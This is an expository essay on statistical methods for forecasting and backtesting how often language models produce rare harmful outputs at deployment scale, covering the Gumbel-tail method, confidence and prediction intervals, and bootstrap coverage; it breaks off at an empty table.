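# Backtesting the coverage of rare-risk forecasts on larger sets of held-out queries

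## Rare failures, small tests and what a backtest checks

Before a company releases a language model, its staff test it on a set of queries, usually hundreds or thousands, and check whether any answer shows a behaviour they want to rule out, such as giving instructions for making a poison gas. After release, the model may process billions of queries every day, according to *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, Anthropic's short account of its own research. A behaviour too rare to appear in the test can therefore still appear in use. In rare-risk forecasting, the forecaster measures something on the small set and extrapolates from it to estimate how bad the worst cases in the large one will be.

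A backtest checks a forecasting method against data the forecaster already has. The forecaster fits the method on a small part of the data, forecasts the rest without using it, and then compares the forecast with the true values. If the forecast comes with an interval, a range meant to contain the true value, the backtest can also show whether 90% intervals contain it about 90% of the time.

### What a clean test leaves open

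Suppose that one query in 100,000 causes the failure. A test of 1,000 randomly drawn queries then misses it with probability (1 − 0.00001)^1,000, or about 99%. A deployment of a million queries from the same source will contain about ten such queries, with roughly a 1 in 22,000 chance of containing none. Zero failures in the test can only rule out, at the usual 95% level, true rates above about 3 in 1,000, and at that rate a million queries would bring about 3,000 failures. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) notes that large-scale use can turn low-probability events into "eventual certainties".

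To forecast from a test in which nothing went wrong, the developer needs a measurement that distinguishes queries that came close to a failure from those that came nowhere near one. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), a paper mostly by Anthropic researchers, provides such a measurement. A language model samples its outputs from a probability distribution, so the same query can produce a refusal ninety-nine times and a usable recipe the hundredth. The paper measures a query's elicitation probability, which is the probability that one sampled output shows the unwanted behaviour. A test that takes one answer per query records only whether that answer showed the behaviour, but elicitation probabilities can differ greatly between queries even when all of them are small.

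Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, showed that checking one answer per request can miss many requests that sometimes get a harmful answer. They gave 313 harmful requests to five safety-trained models, without jailbreaks (wording tricks meant to get round a refusal). When they took only the answer produced by choosing the most likely next token at every step, Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74.0% of the requests got at least one harmful answer. For Microsoft's Phi-4, the share rose from 1.0% to 27.1%.

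Methods of measuring an elicitation probability differ a lot in how much computation they need. A tester can sample many outputs per query and count the fraction that show the behaviour, but 100 samples cannot resolve probabilities below 0.01. Jones and colleagues mostly computed the probability of one specified harmful sentence instead. This takes a single pass through the model and gives values far too small to estimate by sampling, but it ignores every other wording of the same instructions. Angell and colleagues used importance sampling. They drew outputs from a deliberately unsafe version of the model, where harmful answers are common, and weighted each output by the ratio of its probability under the original model to its probability under the unsafe one. Their estimates matched those from brute-force sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

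A failure can be rare because few outputs to a given query show it, or because few queries make it at all likely. Pernice and Aranguri, in *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, estimate how often a model complies with one fixed harmful prompt. They note that Jones and colleagues instead forecast the highest risk among many prompts from a dataset. In their view, the pattern that Jones and colleagues found may reflect differences between the prompts in a dataset more than variation in a model's outputs in a given situation. Wu and Hilton's *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, which Jones and colleagues call the work closest to their own, estimates only how rare the triggering inputs are. The model always gives its most likely output, so each input either triggers the behaviour or does not.

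### The quantities to forecast

The forecaster fits the method on m queries, the evaluation size, and makes the forecast for a larger number n, the deployment size. The extrapolation factor is n divided by m, so a forecast from 1,000 queries to 100,000 has a factor of 100. Jones and colleagues assume that the evaluation and deployment queries come independently from the same distribution, so the two sets differ only in size.

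The tail quantile Q(n) is the elicitation probability that a fraction 1/n of queries reaches or exceeds:

P[elicitation probability ≥ Q(n)] = 1/n.

Q(100) is the threshold for the riskiest 1% of queries, and Q(100,000) is the threshold for the riskiest 0.001%. The tail quantile Q(n) depends on the model, the behaviour and the distribution of queries, not on what happens in a particular deployment. It never falls as n grows. Jones and colleagues argue that a forecast of Q(n) is enough to estimate three measures of deployment risk.

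Worst-query risk is the largest elicitation probability among n sampled queries. When people deliberately misuse a model, it is the elicitation probability of the best attack anyone tried. Jones and colleagues forecast it with Q(n), which stays fixed even though the worst query varies between deployments.

Behaviour frequency is the fraction of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, this is the fraction of queries that produce the behaviour more often than not. The forecaster finds the number n′ at which the tail quantile Q(n′) equals the threshold, and the behaviour frequency is 1/n′. Behaviour frequency is also linked to worst-query risk through a formula that Angell and colleagues use. If a fraction f of queries exceeds the threshold, the worst of n independent queries exceeds it with probability 1 − (1 − f)^n.

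Aggregate risk is the probability of at least one unwanted output when each of n queries gets one answer. With elicitation probabilities p₁ to pₙ, it equals 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ). It can be high even when every query has a low elicitation probability. If 10,000 queries each have an elicitation probability of 0.0001, the worst-query risk is 0.0001, but the aggregate risk is 63% and the expected number of unwanted outputs is one. In a footnote about a million daily queries at one in a million each, Angell and colleagues treat this kind of average as a certainty. Such a model gives one harmful output a day on average, but none on 37% of days. To forecast aggregate risk, Jones and colleagues simulate the deployment. They draw n random positions in the distribution of elicitation probabilities, using measured values where the evaluation set covers that part of the tail and forecast quantiles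 beyond it.

### The Gumbel-tail method, step by step

When n is larger than m, the evaluation set contains no direct measurement of Q(n). Jones and colleagues extrapolate to it with a simple procedure they call the Gumbel-tail method, named after a distribution from the statistics of extremes.

The forecaster first transforms each elicitation probability p into a score,

ψ = −log(−log p),

with natural logarithms throughout. The inner logarithm spreads out probabilities that differ by orders of magnitude. The outer one stretches the result over the whole number line, so that p near 0 gives a strongly negative score and p near 1 a large positive one. A probability of one in a million has a score of −2.63, a probability of 0.01 a score of −1.53, and a probability of 0.5 a score of 0.37. A higher p always means a higher score, so the ranking of queries stays the same. A query whose estimated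 probability is exactly zero has no finite score, and this is a practical nuisance when the estimates come from sampling. In their experiments with sampled outputs, Jones and colleagues raised the number of outputs per query from 100 to 500 wherever fewer than ten queries had shown the behaviour at all.

The method uses only the ten highest scores in the evaluation set. For each one, the forecaster uses its rank to estimate the survival probability, which is the fraction of all queries that score higher. A standard estimate for the i-th highest of m scores is i/(m + 1), so in a set of 1,000, the top score gets 1/1,001 and the tenth gets 10/1,001. Jones and colleagues do not state which estimate they used. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) inferred that it was i/(m + 1) from the points and fitted line in the opening figure of Jones and colleagues' paper.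 They add that dividing by m instead would barely change the forecast.

The forecaster then regresses the logarithm of the survival probability on the score by ordinary least squares, which gives a straight line

log S(ψ) = aψ + b.

The slope a is negative, since fewer queries reach higher scores. To forecast for a deployment of n queries, the forecaster extends the line to the point where the survival probability equals 1/n. Write q for the score at that point. Then

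log(1/n) = aq + b, and since log(1/n) = −log n, q = −(log n + b)/a.

The last step undoes the transformation by computing Q(n) = exp(−exp(−q)). The result lies between 0 and 1 for any value of q, so the extrapolation always produces a valid probability.

Equation 5 of the paper by Jones and colleagues has log n − b, which does not follow from the two lines above it. The minus sign appears to be a slip. Schwarzer and Niekum give the formula with log n + b.

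Substituting q into the last step gives the growth the method predicts, −log Q(n) = exp(b/a) · n^(1/a). Because a is negative, this is a power law that shrinks as n grows, so every tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies −log Q(n) by the same factor below one. This is the scaling law that Jones and colleagues report. It applies to the logarithm of the elicitation probability and not to the probability itself, which would soon pass 1 if it grew as a power of n.

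Jones and colleagues compare the method with a simpler log-normal baseline. The baseline fits a normal distribution to the scores of all m evaluation queries (so that −log p is log-normal) by estimating its mean and standard deviation. The forecast of worst-query risk is the expected maximum of n draws from that distribution.

### Why a straight line, and when it bends

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics about the largest of many random draws, supplies the argument for the line. By its central theorem, that of Fisher, Tippett and Gnedenko, the maximum of a large number N of independent draws approaches one of only three types of distribution after suitable rescaling, provided that it settles down to any limit at all. One of the three is the Gumbel distribution, for which the probability that the maximum stays at or below x is

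exp(−exp(−(x − μ)/β)),

where μ sets the location and β the spread.

Getting from the maximum back to a single query takes one more step. If a single score exceeds x with probability S(x), then all N scores stay at or below x with probability (1 − S(x))^N, which is very close to exp(−N·S(x)) when S(x) is small. Setting this equal to the Gumbel expression and taking logarithms gives

log S(x) = −x/β + μ/β − log N.

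That is a straight line in x with slope −1/β. Jones and colleagues get the same slope by expanding the Gumbel survival function for large x.

The theorem does not determine which of the three types applies. Jones and colleagues support their choice of Gumbel with an analogy to the scaling laws of model training, in which the logarithm of a model's average loss falls predictably as the logarithm of the computation spent rises. They reason that drawing more queries and keeping the worst is also a kind of optimisation, so the score of the worst query might rise in proportion to log n. They present this only as intuition, and whether real elicitation probabilities behave this way is an empirical question.

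The derivation above holds for scores near the typical maximum of N draws. A forecast from 1,000 queries to 100,000 needs the same slope to hold at both values of N, and a Gumbel limit does not imply that it will. For example, the maxima of standard normal scores approach a Gumbel distribution. The line that touches their log survival curve at the one-in-1,000 score, 3.09, predicts a one-in-100,000 score of 4.46, but the true value is 4.26. The line forecasts too high because the curve keeps bending downward, though less and less in relative terms. If the tail is heavier than exponential, the curve bends the other way and the line forecasts too low, which is the dangerous direction for a safety estimate.

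Schwarzer and Niekum state the requirements as two assumptions. The log survival probability must stay nearly linear in the score out to the deployment size, which rules out normal, Pareto and bounded tails, among others. The evaluation set must also contain the kinds of queries that will have the highest scores in deployment, which is a stronger demand than drawing both sets from one distribution. Their example is a kind of prompt that occurs once in a hundred million. An evaluation of a million prompts will probably contain none of these, while a deployment of ten billion will contain about a hundred. If such prompts are much riskier than the rest, the ten highest evaluation scores come from the wrong population, and the line can fit them perfectly and still be far too low. Fitting a different curve would not help when the common queries carry little information about the rare ones.

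There is also noise, even with a perfectly straight tail, because ten scores from one random set of queries will give a somewhat different line from ten scores in another. Schwarzer and Niekum also prove that the usual rank-based survival estimates make the highest score look slightly less extreme, on average, than it is. As a result, the average forecast from ten points on a straight tail is too high, whatever the extrapolation factor.

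### A worked example

Suppose a developer measures elicitation probabilities on an evaluation set and finds that the query at the top-1% mark has p = 10⁻⁶ and the query at the top-0.1% mark has p = 10⁻⁴. These are estimates of Q(100) and Q(1,000). Two points determine a line, so the example doesn't need the regression.

Between the first point and the second, −log p falls by a third, from 13.82 to 9.21, while n grows tenfold. Under the Gumbel-tail method, it keeps falling by a third with each further tenfold increase in n.

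| n | −log Q(n) | Score | Q(n) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13.82 | −2.63 | 0.000001 | measured |
| 1,000 | 9.21 | −2.22 | 0.0001 | measured |
| 10,000 | 6.14 | −1.81 | 0.002 | forecast |
| 100,000 | 4.09 | −1.41 | 0.017 | forecast |

In this evaluation, the query at the top-0.1% mark gives the unwanted output once in 10,000 tries. The forecast is that the riskiest query in a deployment of 100,000 will give it about once in 60 tries. The growth also slows as it should, from a factor of 100 between the two measured points to a factor of about 22 and then about 8.

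The same line gives behaviour frequencies. It reaches a threshold of 0.01 at n′ of about 51,000, so the forecast is that about one query in 51,000 has an elicitation probability above 1%. For a threshold of 0.5, the forecast is one in 2.4 billion, but it would be rash to trust that figure because the line extends more than six orders of magnitude past the last measurement.

The example also shows that the sign in the formula should be a plus. The line has slope a = −5.68 and intercept b = −19.5, and with a plus sign the formula gives the values in the table. With the minus sign printed in the paper, it gives Q(10,000) = 0.994 and Q(1,000) = 0.99, but the measured value at 1,000 was 0.0001. A formula that is off by four orders of magnitude at a measured point can hardly have produced the published forecasts, so the error is probably only in the paper's text.

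If the query at the top-0.1% mark had an elicitation probability of 10⁻³·⁵ instead of 10⁻⁴, the forecast for 100,000 queries would be 0.064. At 10⁻⁴·⁵, it would be 0.003. Changing this one measurement by half an order of magnitude either way therefore moves the forecast across a more than twentyfold range. A regression on ten points is steadier than a line through two, but small errors near the end of the data still grow with distance along the line. A developer who reads "0.017" can't tell whether the data also allow 0.003 or 0.064, and that range may matter more than the central figure for a decision about release.

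### From a forecast to a test of coverage

The usual remedy is to state an interval. Instead of 0.017 alone, the forecaster gives a range, say 0.003 to 0.064, and a level, say 90%. That level is the nominal coverage, the share of such intervals that the forecaster claims will contain their targets. Empirical coverage is the share that do. If 150 of 200 intervals stated at 90% contain their targets, the empirical coverage is 75%, and the intervals were too narrow, in the wrong place, or both. Empirical coverage means little without the widths of the intervals, because a range from 0 to 1 contains every elicitation probability but is useless as a forecast.

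An accurate central forecast does not guarantee coverage. *Extreme Conformal Prediction* (2025), a statistics paper on intervals for extreme events in general, gives a reason that applies to tails of most shapes. When an interval ends at an estimated extreme quantile, an estimate that is slightly too low loses more coverage than one that is too high by the same amount gains, because outcomes become sparser further out. Coverage therefore falls short on average even when the errors balance around the right value, so it has to be checked.

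For forecasts across numbers of queries, the check goes as follows.

1. Split. Take a large pool of queries with measured elicitation probabilities, and divide it at random into an evaluation set of size m and a held-out set of size n that the fitting never touches.
2. Fit. Apply the forecasting method to the evaluation set alone.
3. State an interval. Write down a range for a named quantity, such as the worst-query risk among the n held-out queries, with its nominal coverage, before looking at the held-out set.
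4. Measure. Find the actual value of that quantity in the held-out set.
5. Count. Record whether the interval contained it, repeat with other splits, behaviours and models, and compare the share of hits with the nominal coverage.

One pass through the first four steps makes one trial, which pairs one fitted forecast with one held-out outcome. Each trial uses more queries as n grows, so a pool of 100,000 yields nine separate trials with m = 1,000 and n = 10,000, but only one with n = 90,000. The held-out set also has to be small enough to measure, so a backtest always covers far fewer queries than the deployment the developer cares about. Jones and colleagues went at most three orders of magnitude beyond the evaluation size, because they judged that measuring real deployment scales would take millions to billions of queries. A deployment of a billion queries is six orders of magnitude larger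 than a test set of a thousand.

Jones and colleagues carried out the split, the fit and the measurement, and their forecasts of worst-query risk were often within a factor of ten of the measured value. But they gave only point forecasts, without intervals, so coverage could not be measured. They knew that the forecasts depended on which queries happened to be in the evaluation set, and that the deployment outcome is itself random. One of the improvements they left to later work was to "add uncertainty estimates to our forecasts".

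Later work addresses related problems. Schwarzer and Niekum fine-tune the model so that the forecast fits it better, and measure the result by the squared error of the point forecast. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* proposes a family of scoring rules for estimates of rare probabilities, with an adjustable difference between the penalties for underestimates and overestimates, but these rules score a single number rather than an interval. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) comes closest to stating an interval. It draws approximate 95% bands around extrapolated failure rates and shows them alongside direct counts, one of them 8 failures in 100,000 outputs. The bands widen with the distance of the extrapolation, as they should. However, the extrapolation is across levels of amplification of the failure, not numbers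 of queries, and the bands leave out any uncertainty about whether the line is straight. As of October 2026, no published study appears to state intervals for a language model's risk at a larger number of queries and count how often they contain the measured outcome.

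## What the interval has to contain

In the worked example, the forecast for a deployment of 100,000 queries was 0.017. A forecaster could add a range meant to contain either the tail quantile Q(100,000) or the highest elicitation probability among the 100,000 queries that users actually send. These targets need ranges with different centres and widths, so anyone who checks coverage against the wrong one will misjudge the method.

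### A fixed quantile and a random maximum

A range for the fixed but unknown Q(n) is a confidence interval, while a range for the worst query, which varies from one deployment to the next, is a prediction interval. *Extrapolation-Aware Nonparametric Statistical Inference* (2024) draws the same distinction for regression, where a confidence interval reflects uncertainty about the estimated function and a prediction interval reflects uncertainty about the prediction.

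Statisticians who study floods and rainfall face the same choice. They usually report the T-year return level, the value that a year's maximum exceeds with probability 1/T. Belzile and Davison (2020), in *Improved inference on risk measures for univariate extremes*, point out that a return level is a parameter of a distribution, so someone who knew it perfectly would still be uncertain about future events. *Predicting hazards of climate extremes* (2025) replaces extrapolated quantiles with predictive distributions because the quantiles may understate the uncertainty about how severe future events will be.

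A short calculation shows how far apart the targets are. A fraction 1/n of queries reaches Q(n), so the formula that links behaviour frequency to worst-query risk gives

P[worst query exceeds Q(n)] = 1 − (1 − 1/n)^n.

This is 65.1% for n = 10 and 63.4% for n = 100, and it approaches 1 − 1/e, or 63.2%, as n grows. The shape of the tail doesn't matter, provided that no sizeable group of queries has exactly the same elicitation probability at that point. Belzile and Davison give the same 63% for the chance of exceeding a T-year level within T years. In their approximation, the probability is 37% for no exceedances, 37% for one, 18% for two and 6% for three.

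A forecaster who knew Q(n) exactly would therefore seem to underestimate the worst query in 63% of trials. Jones and colleagues, who use Q(n) as their forecast of the worst query, write that an unbiased method should underestimate 50% of the time. That benchmark fits a forecast of the median of the maximum, which is about Q(1.44n). In the worked example the median is 0.022 instead of 0.017. The two numbers are close, but aiming at one or the other changes the expected rate of underestimates by 13 percentage points. Against 63%, the 34% that they observed for the Gumbel-tail method is a larger lean towards overestimation than it seems against 50%. (Noise in the forecast pulls the benchmark back somewhat. With symmetric noise of the size calculated below, it would be about 58%.)

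Even perfect knowledge of the tail leaves a wide prediction interval. For any tail shape, the worst of n queries lies between Q(n/3) and Q(19.5n) in 90% of deployments. On the line from the worked example, this range runs from 0.007 to 0.088. No evaluation, however large, can make a prediction interval of this kind much narrower while keeping its coverage at 90%.

### Where the errors come from

That scatter is one of four sources of error in a forecast of the worst query. The others are the choice of queries in the evaluation set, noise in each measured elicitation probability, and a wrong assumption about the shape of the tail. A confidence interval for Q(n) has to allow for these three, and a prediction interval for all four.

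More evaluation queries shorten the extrapolation, which reduces the error from the choice of queries. They also let the forecaster fit more than ten scores without including scores from the ordinary part of the distribution. Extra queries help less if they resemble one another, as they might if one user tried twenty versions of the same request. Carl, Padoan and Rizzelli (2025), in *Accurate Bayesian inference for tail risk extrapolation in time series*, show that a fit that treats dependent observations as independent can still give useful estimates, but its variance has to account for the dependence.

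Adding queries can make the error from measurement noise worse. Suppose that every query has a true elicitation probability of 0.01 and that a tester estimates each one from 100 outputs. Among 1,000 queries, the highest estimate will usually be 0.05 or 0.06 by chance. Among 100,000 queries, it will usually be 0.07 or 0.08. The highest estimate rises with the number of queries, although the true Q(n) is 0.01 for every n. Morozov (2023), in *Inference on Extreme Quantiles of Unobserved Individual Heterogeneity*, studies this problem for quantities such as the productivity of individual firms, and stresses that estimation noise does not average out at extreme quantiles as it does in a mean. Morozov's intervals need enough measurements per unit (here, outputs per query) relative to the number of units, and this requirement can be stricter when the quantity has an upper limit, as a probability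 does.

Sampling more outputs per query reduces the noise, although Angell and colleagues found queries whose harmful outputs appeared only after 10,000 or more samples. Computing the probability of one specified sentence directly avoids sampling noise. When a backtest uses sampled outputs, the tester's measurements of the held-out queries contain the same noise. In the example where every query has a true value of 0.01, an interval around 0.07 would contain the measured maximum but miss the true one. The forecaster therefore has to state whether the interval is for the measured maximum or the true maximum.

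An error in the tail shape may persist with any practical amount of data. Carl and colleagues note that the standard model for values above a high threshold is wrong at any fixed threshold, so estimates based on it may be biased. A larger evaluation set helps if the forecaster uses it to fit the model to more extreme scores, where a smooth tail is usually closer to its limiting shape. It helps much less when the evaluation set lacks a rare, riskier kind of query. If that kind makes up one query in 10,000, an evaluation set of m = 1,000 queries and a deployment of n = 100,000 give about a 90% chance that only the deployment contains any.

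With m raised to 10,000, the evaluation set would contain one such query on average, and the forecast would depend heavily on whether it happened to contain none, one or three. Schwarzer and Niekum warn of large forecast variance in this middle range. By their analysis, the top ten scores usually all come from the rare kind only when the expected number of such queries is much larger than ten. That would require well over 100,000 evaluation queries, more than the deployment itself contains. The width formulas in the next part leave out tail-shape error and measurement noise, so they describe the best case.

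### How wide the interval should be

Suppose the scores have an exponential tail, as the Gumbel-tail method assumes when it fits a straight line. The tail's scale β is how much the score rises each time queries become rarer by a factor of e, and it equals −1/a, where a is the slope of the fitted line. A likelihood fit to the top k scores estimates β as their average excess over the k-th highest. To reach Q(n), the forecaster starts at the k-th highest score, which about k queries in m reach, and adds β for each factor of e between k/m and 1/n, for a total of β ln(kn/m).

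Both ingredients have a variance of about β²/k in large samples, and they are independent. The error in β counts once for every step, so the variance of the estimated score at Q(n) is about

β²(1 + ln²(kn/m))/k.

For the worst query, the forecaster adds the variance of a Gumbel distribution with spread β, which is π²β²/6, or about 1.64β². It also moves the centre up by 0.58β, because the average maximum lies above Q(n). Schwarzer and Niekum report the same 1.6 as the part of the squared error that no forecast from the evaluation set can remove.

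In the worked example, m = 1,000 and n = 100,000, and the slope of −5.68 gives β = 0.176. If the line was fitted to the top ten scores, kn/m is 1,000 and its logarithm is 6.91, so the variance is 0.031 × 48.7/10 = 0.151 and the standard error is 0.39. A 90% interval extends 1.645 standard errors, or 0.64, on either side of the forecast score of −1.41. Converting the endpoints back to probabilities gives a confidence interval for Q(100,000) of about 0.0004 to 0.12.

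The forecast is 0.017, and the upper end of its interval is nearly 300 times the lower end. Almost all of this width comes from the slope, since the k-th highest score contributes only 1/49 of the variance.

The forecaster should calculate the ends of the interval before converting them to the probability scale. Converting the standard error first and then adding and subtracting it would give an interval from −0.027 to 0.060, which includes negative probabilities and has an upper end half as high as it should be. Belzile and Davison found a similarly lopsided interval for Venezuelan rainfall. Their estimate of a typical fifty-year maximum for one day was 148 mm, with a 95% interval from 109 to 247 mm. They warn that a symmetric interval there could severely understate the risk.

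Keeping m = 1,000 and k = 10, and assuming that the tail stays straight all the way, the formula gives these 90% intervals:

| Deployment size n | Extrapolation factor | Forecast of Q(n) | Confidence interval for Q(n) | Prediction interval for the worst query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 | 0.002 | 0.00008 to 0.019 | 0.00008 to 0.05 |
| 100,000 | 100 | 0.017 | 0.0004 to 0.12 | 0.0005 to 0.18 |
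| 1 million | 1,000 | 0.065 | 0.002 to 0.31 | 0.002 to 0.38 |
| 1 billion | 1 million | 0.45 | 0.03 to 0.83 | 0.04 to 0.85 |

On the score scale, every tenfold increase in n widens the confidence interval by about 0.21 on each side. Some of this growth isn't visible on the probability scale because probabilities can't go above 1. Chance in the deployment accounts for 43% of the variance when n increases by a factor of 10, but only 6% when it increases by a factor of a million, where most of the variance comes from uncertainty in the slope.

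More evaluation data narrows the interval mainly if the forecaster also fits more scores. For n = 100,000, going from 1,000 to 10,000 evaluation queries while still fitting ten scores gives a confidence interval of 0.002 to 0.07. Fitting the top 100 of the 10,000 scores gives 0.007 to 0.035. However, fitting more scores means including lower ones, where the curve may bend more.

The formula is only a rough guide to the method that Jones and colleagues used. It is a large-sample approximation, but they had only ten scores and fitted the line by regression, not by likelihood. Schwarzer and Niekum give exact results for exponential scores with 44 evaluation queries, 891 deployment queries and k = 10. In units of β², the mean squared error against the worst query is 5.5 for the best unbiased forecast and 10.4 for the regression, while the formula gives 4.6. The regression's root-mean-square error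 is therefore about one and a half times what the formula implies here.

The regression is biased upward, and a variance formula doesn't include that part of its error. With k = 10, a large evaluation set and an extrapolation factor of 100, Schwarzer and Niekum calculate that the forecast overshoots Q(n) by an average of 2.10β on a straight tail. If the true value in the worked example were 0.017, the average forecast score would correspond to about 0.059. That bias is almost as large as the standard error of 0.39, so an interval centred on the regression forecast would be too high as well as too narrow.

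With these widths, if a backtest checked a correct 90% confidence interval for Q(n) against the observed worst query, the interval would contain that query in about 84% of trials with a factor of 100, and most of the misses would be above it. With a factor of 10, it would contain the worst query in about 79%. The rate falls as the estimate of Q(n) improves, because the interval shrinks towards a point while the worst query still varies. A tester who saw 79% might wrongly conclude that the method was overconfident.

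### When the forecast is a rate

To forecast behaviour frequency, the forecaster uses the same line in reverse to get a rate from a threshold. An error of δ in the score multiplies the estimated rate by exp(δ/β), so an error of 0.39, the standard error above, changes the estimated rate by a factor of nine.

The size of the error in the rate, relative to the error in the quantile, depends on the threshold. With β = 0.176, a forecast quantile that is 10% too low near 0.01 makes the rate about 12% too low. Near 0.5, the same 10% error makes the rate less than half its correct value. Near 0.9, an error of just 1% makes the rate 40% too low, because as probabilities approach 1, large differences in rarity correspond to small differences in probability. Jones and colleagues saw this effect in their log-normal baseline, whose moderate underestimates of extreme quantiles became extreme underestimates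 of behaviour frequency.

In the worked example, the forecast was that one query in 51,000 would have an elicitation probability above 0.01. By the same approximation, the 90% confidence interval runs from about one in 1,900 to one in 1.4 million. For a threshold of 0.5, the forecast was one in 2.4 billion, and the interval runs from about one in 340,000 to one in 17 trillion.

One example of a far-tail rate estimate comes from the Venezuelan state of Vargas, where about 911 mm of rain fell in three days in December 1999 and landslides killed an estimated 30,000 people. Belzile and Davison recount that a fit to annual maximum rainfall up to 1998 implied such an event about once in 18 million years. More sophisticated models gave much more reasonable figures.

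A backtest of behaviour frequency has to distinguish the underlying rate, which is fixed, from the count in the held-out set, which varies by chance. If the true rate is one in 100,000, a held-out set of 100,000 queries has a 37% chance of containing no query above the threshold and a 26% chance of containing two or more. A confidence interval for the rate that lies entirely above zero will therefore miss the observed fraction at least 37% of the time, even if it always contains the true rate. To score the method against held-out counts, the forecaster needs a prediction interval for the count, which in this example would have to include zero.

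### Upper bounds for safety decisions

A developer deciding whether to release a model needs to know that the risk is probably no higher than some value, and a one-sided bound is enough for this. The developer seldom needs to know that the risk is at least 0.0004. The upper end of a 90% interval with equal tails is also a 95% upper bound. In the worked example, the 95% upper bound is 0.12 for Q(100,000) and 0.18 for the worst query. If the developer had decided in advance not to release a model with a worst-query risk above 0.1, the central forecast of 0.017 would be well under that limit, but both upper bounds would exceed it.

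Two-sided coverage can be correct even when the upper bounds are too low. Suppose a method's 90% intervals contain the outcome in exactly 90% of trials, but the outcome is above the interval in every miss. The upper bounds then fail in 10% of trials when they should fail in 5%. Safety decisions require counting the misses above the interval separately, because underestimates give developers what Jones and colleagues call a "false sense of security".

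Schwarzer and Niekum argue that the regression's tendency to overshoot is an unreliable safety margin, because the size of the overshoot depends on k, on the extrapolation factor and on the shape of the tail. On a straight tail with k = 10, the average overshoot of the worst query is 0.28β at a factor of 2 and 2.26β at a factor of 1,000. A rare, risky kind of query could eliminate this margin. They suggest making the forecast accurate and then adding a deliberate margin, or comparing a confidence bound with the limit.

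The developer also has to decide what the 95% refers to. A 95% upper prediction bound should fail in 5% of trials, where each trial pairs a new evaluation set with one deployment. But a developer has only one evaluation set, and if it happens to give a line that is too low, the bound will fail in far more than 5% of the deployments that follow. A stricter requirement is 95% confidence that at least 95% of deployments stay below the bound. This requires an upper confidence bound on Q(19.5n), since the worst query stays below that quantile in 95% of deployments. In the worked example, the stricter requirement raises the bound from 0.18 to about 0.38.

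## How intervals are computed and how often they cover a known truth

The upper bounds in the worked example, 0.12 for Q(100,000) and 0.18 for the worst query, came from a large-sample formula. Several other methods can compute an interval from the same evaluation set, but their upper bounds differ considerably, and the upper bound matters most for a decision about release. Some of these methods fail even when the tail is perfectly straight.

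Statisticians compare methods for computing intervals by simulation. They draw a data set from a distribution whose true extreme quantile they know, compute an interval with each method, and check whether it contains the true value. They repeat this hundreds or thousands of times with fresh data.

### Resampling the evaluation set

In the ordinary bootstrap, the forecaster draws m queries with replacement from the m evaluation queries, so some appear more than once and others not at all. They recompute the estimate on this resample, repeat this many times, and take the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile of the results as a 90% interval. The method works well for an average but badly for a maximum.

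A resample includes the riskiest evaluation query with probability 1 − (1 − 1/m)^m, or about 63%, and its maximum is then the original maximum. In another 23% of resamples, the maximum is the second-highest measured value. With m = 1,000, the 90% interval runs from the third-highest measured value to the highest. The upper end can't be higher at any confidence level, because no resample contains a query riskier than the riskiest one in the evaluation set.

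This does not work for a deployment of n = 100,000 queries. Each of the 101,000 queries in the evaluation set (m = 1,000) and the deployment is equally likely to be the riskiest, so the worst deployment query is riskier than every evaluation query with probability n/(m + n), or 99%. A nominal 90% interval therefore has at most 1% coverage.

The same thing happens when a tester takes one answer per query and sees no failures. Every resample then also contains no failures, so the bootstrap interval for the failure rate runs from 0 to 0 at any nominal coverage, even though the true rate could be well above zero.

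One fix is to draw resamples much smaller than the original set. The largest of 100 values drawn from a set of 1,000 is usually below the set's maximum, much as the set's maximum is below that of a larger population. After rescaling, the spread of the small-sample results gives an interval. Deuber, Li and colleagues (2023) tested such a method in *Estimation and Inference of Extremal Quantile Treatment Effects for Heavy-Tailed Distributions*, using it to estimate the difference between extreme quantiles with and without a treatment. For each setting, they simulated 1,000 data sets of 1,000 to 5,000 observations and computed nominal 90% intervals.

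The small-resample method did quite well when about five observations lay beyond the quantile, but its coverage could drop far below 90% when the expected number was one or less. Deuber and colleagues, who show these rates only in a graph, suggest this may be because the estimate at the centre of the interval takes the quantile directly from the data, without extrapolating, and so becomes biased near the edge of the data.

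When Deuber and colleagues instead bootstrapped an estimate that extrapolates from a fitted tail, coverage was close to 90%. So resampling can work if the forecaster refits the tail on every resample and extrapolates from it. For the Gumbel-tail method, this means fitting a new line to the ten highest scores in each resample. But Deuber and colleagues fitted the tail to far more data, about 89 of 1,000 observations. Because resamples contain duplicates, the ten highest scores in each would include only about six different values, which is very few for fitting a line that must extend a hundred times beyond the data.

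Morozov also uses subsets of the sample, for the case where each value is a noisy estimate. His intervals use ratios of the highest measured values, and he recomputes those ratios on the subsets to estimate how much they vary. In his simulations, coverage in the tail was good when each unit had enough measurements, but the results could be misleading when there were too few. The other intervals in this section treat the measured elicitation probabilities as exact.

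### Intervals from a fitted tail

A forecaster who assumes a straight tail does not need to resample queries. In the parametric bootstrap, the forecaster simulates new top scores from the fitted tail, refits the tail to each simulated set, and uses the spread of the resulting forecasts to set the interval. This avoids the duplicates that resampling produces, but it treats the fitted tail as the true one.

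The likelihood is the probability density that a model assigns to the observed scores. To compute a profile-likelihood interval, the forecaster finds the highest likelihood the model can reach at each candidate value of Q(n), and keeps the candidate if that likelihood is at least a set fraction of the overall maximum, usually about 26% for a 90% interval. The interval can extend further on one side of the estimate than on the other, unlike the symmetric interval from the variance formula (the delta method).

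A Bayesian forecaster starts with a prior distribution for the unknown scale β of the tail, updates it with the observed scores, and takes the middle 90% of the updated distribution as the interval. A common prior treats every order of magnitude of β as equally plausible.

If the tail is exactly straight, the coverage of all four intervals can be calculated without simulation. The table applies them to the worked example, where ten scores exceed the starting point (the score that 1% of queries reach) by 0.176 on average. It treats the starting point as known, so the first upper end is 0.11 instead of 0.12.

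| Method | 90% interval for Q(100,000) | True value above the interval | True value below the interval |
|---|---|---|---|
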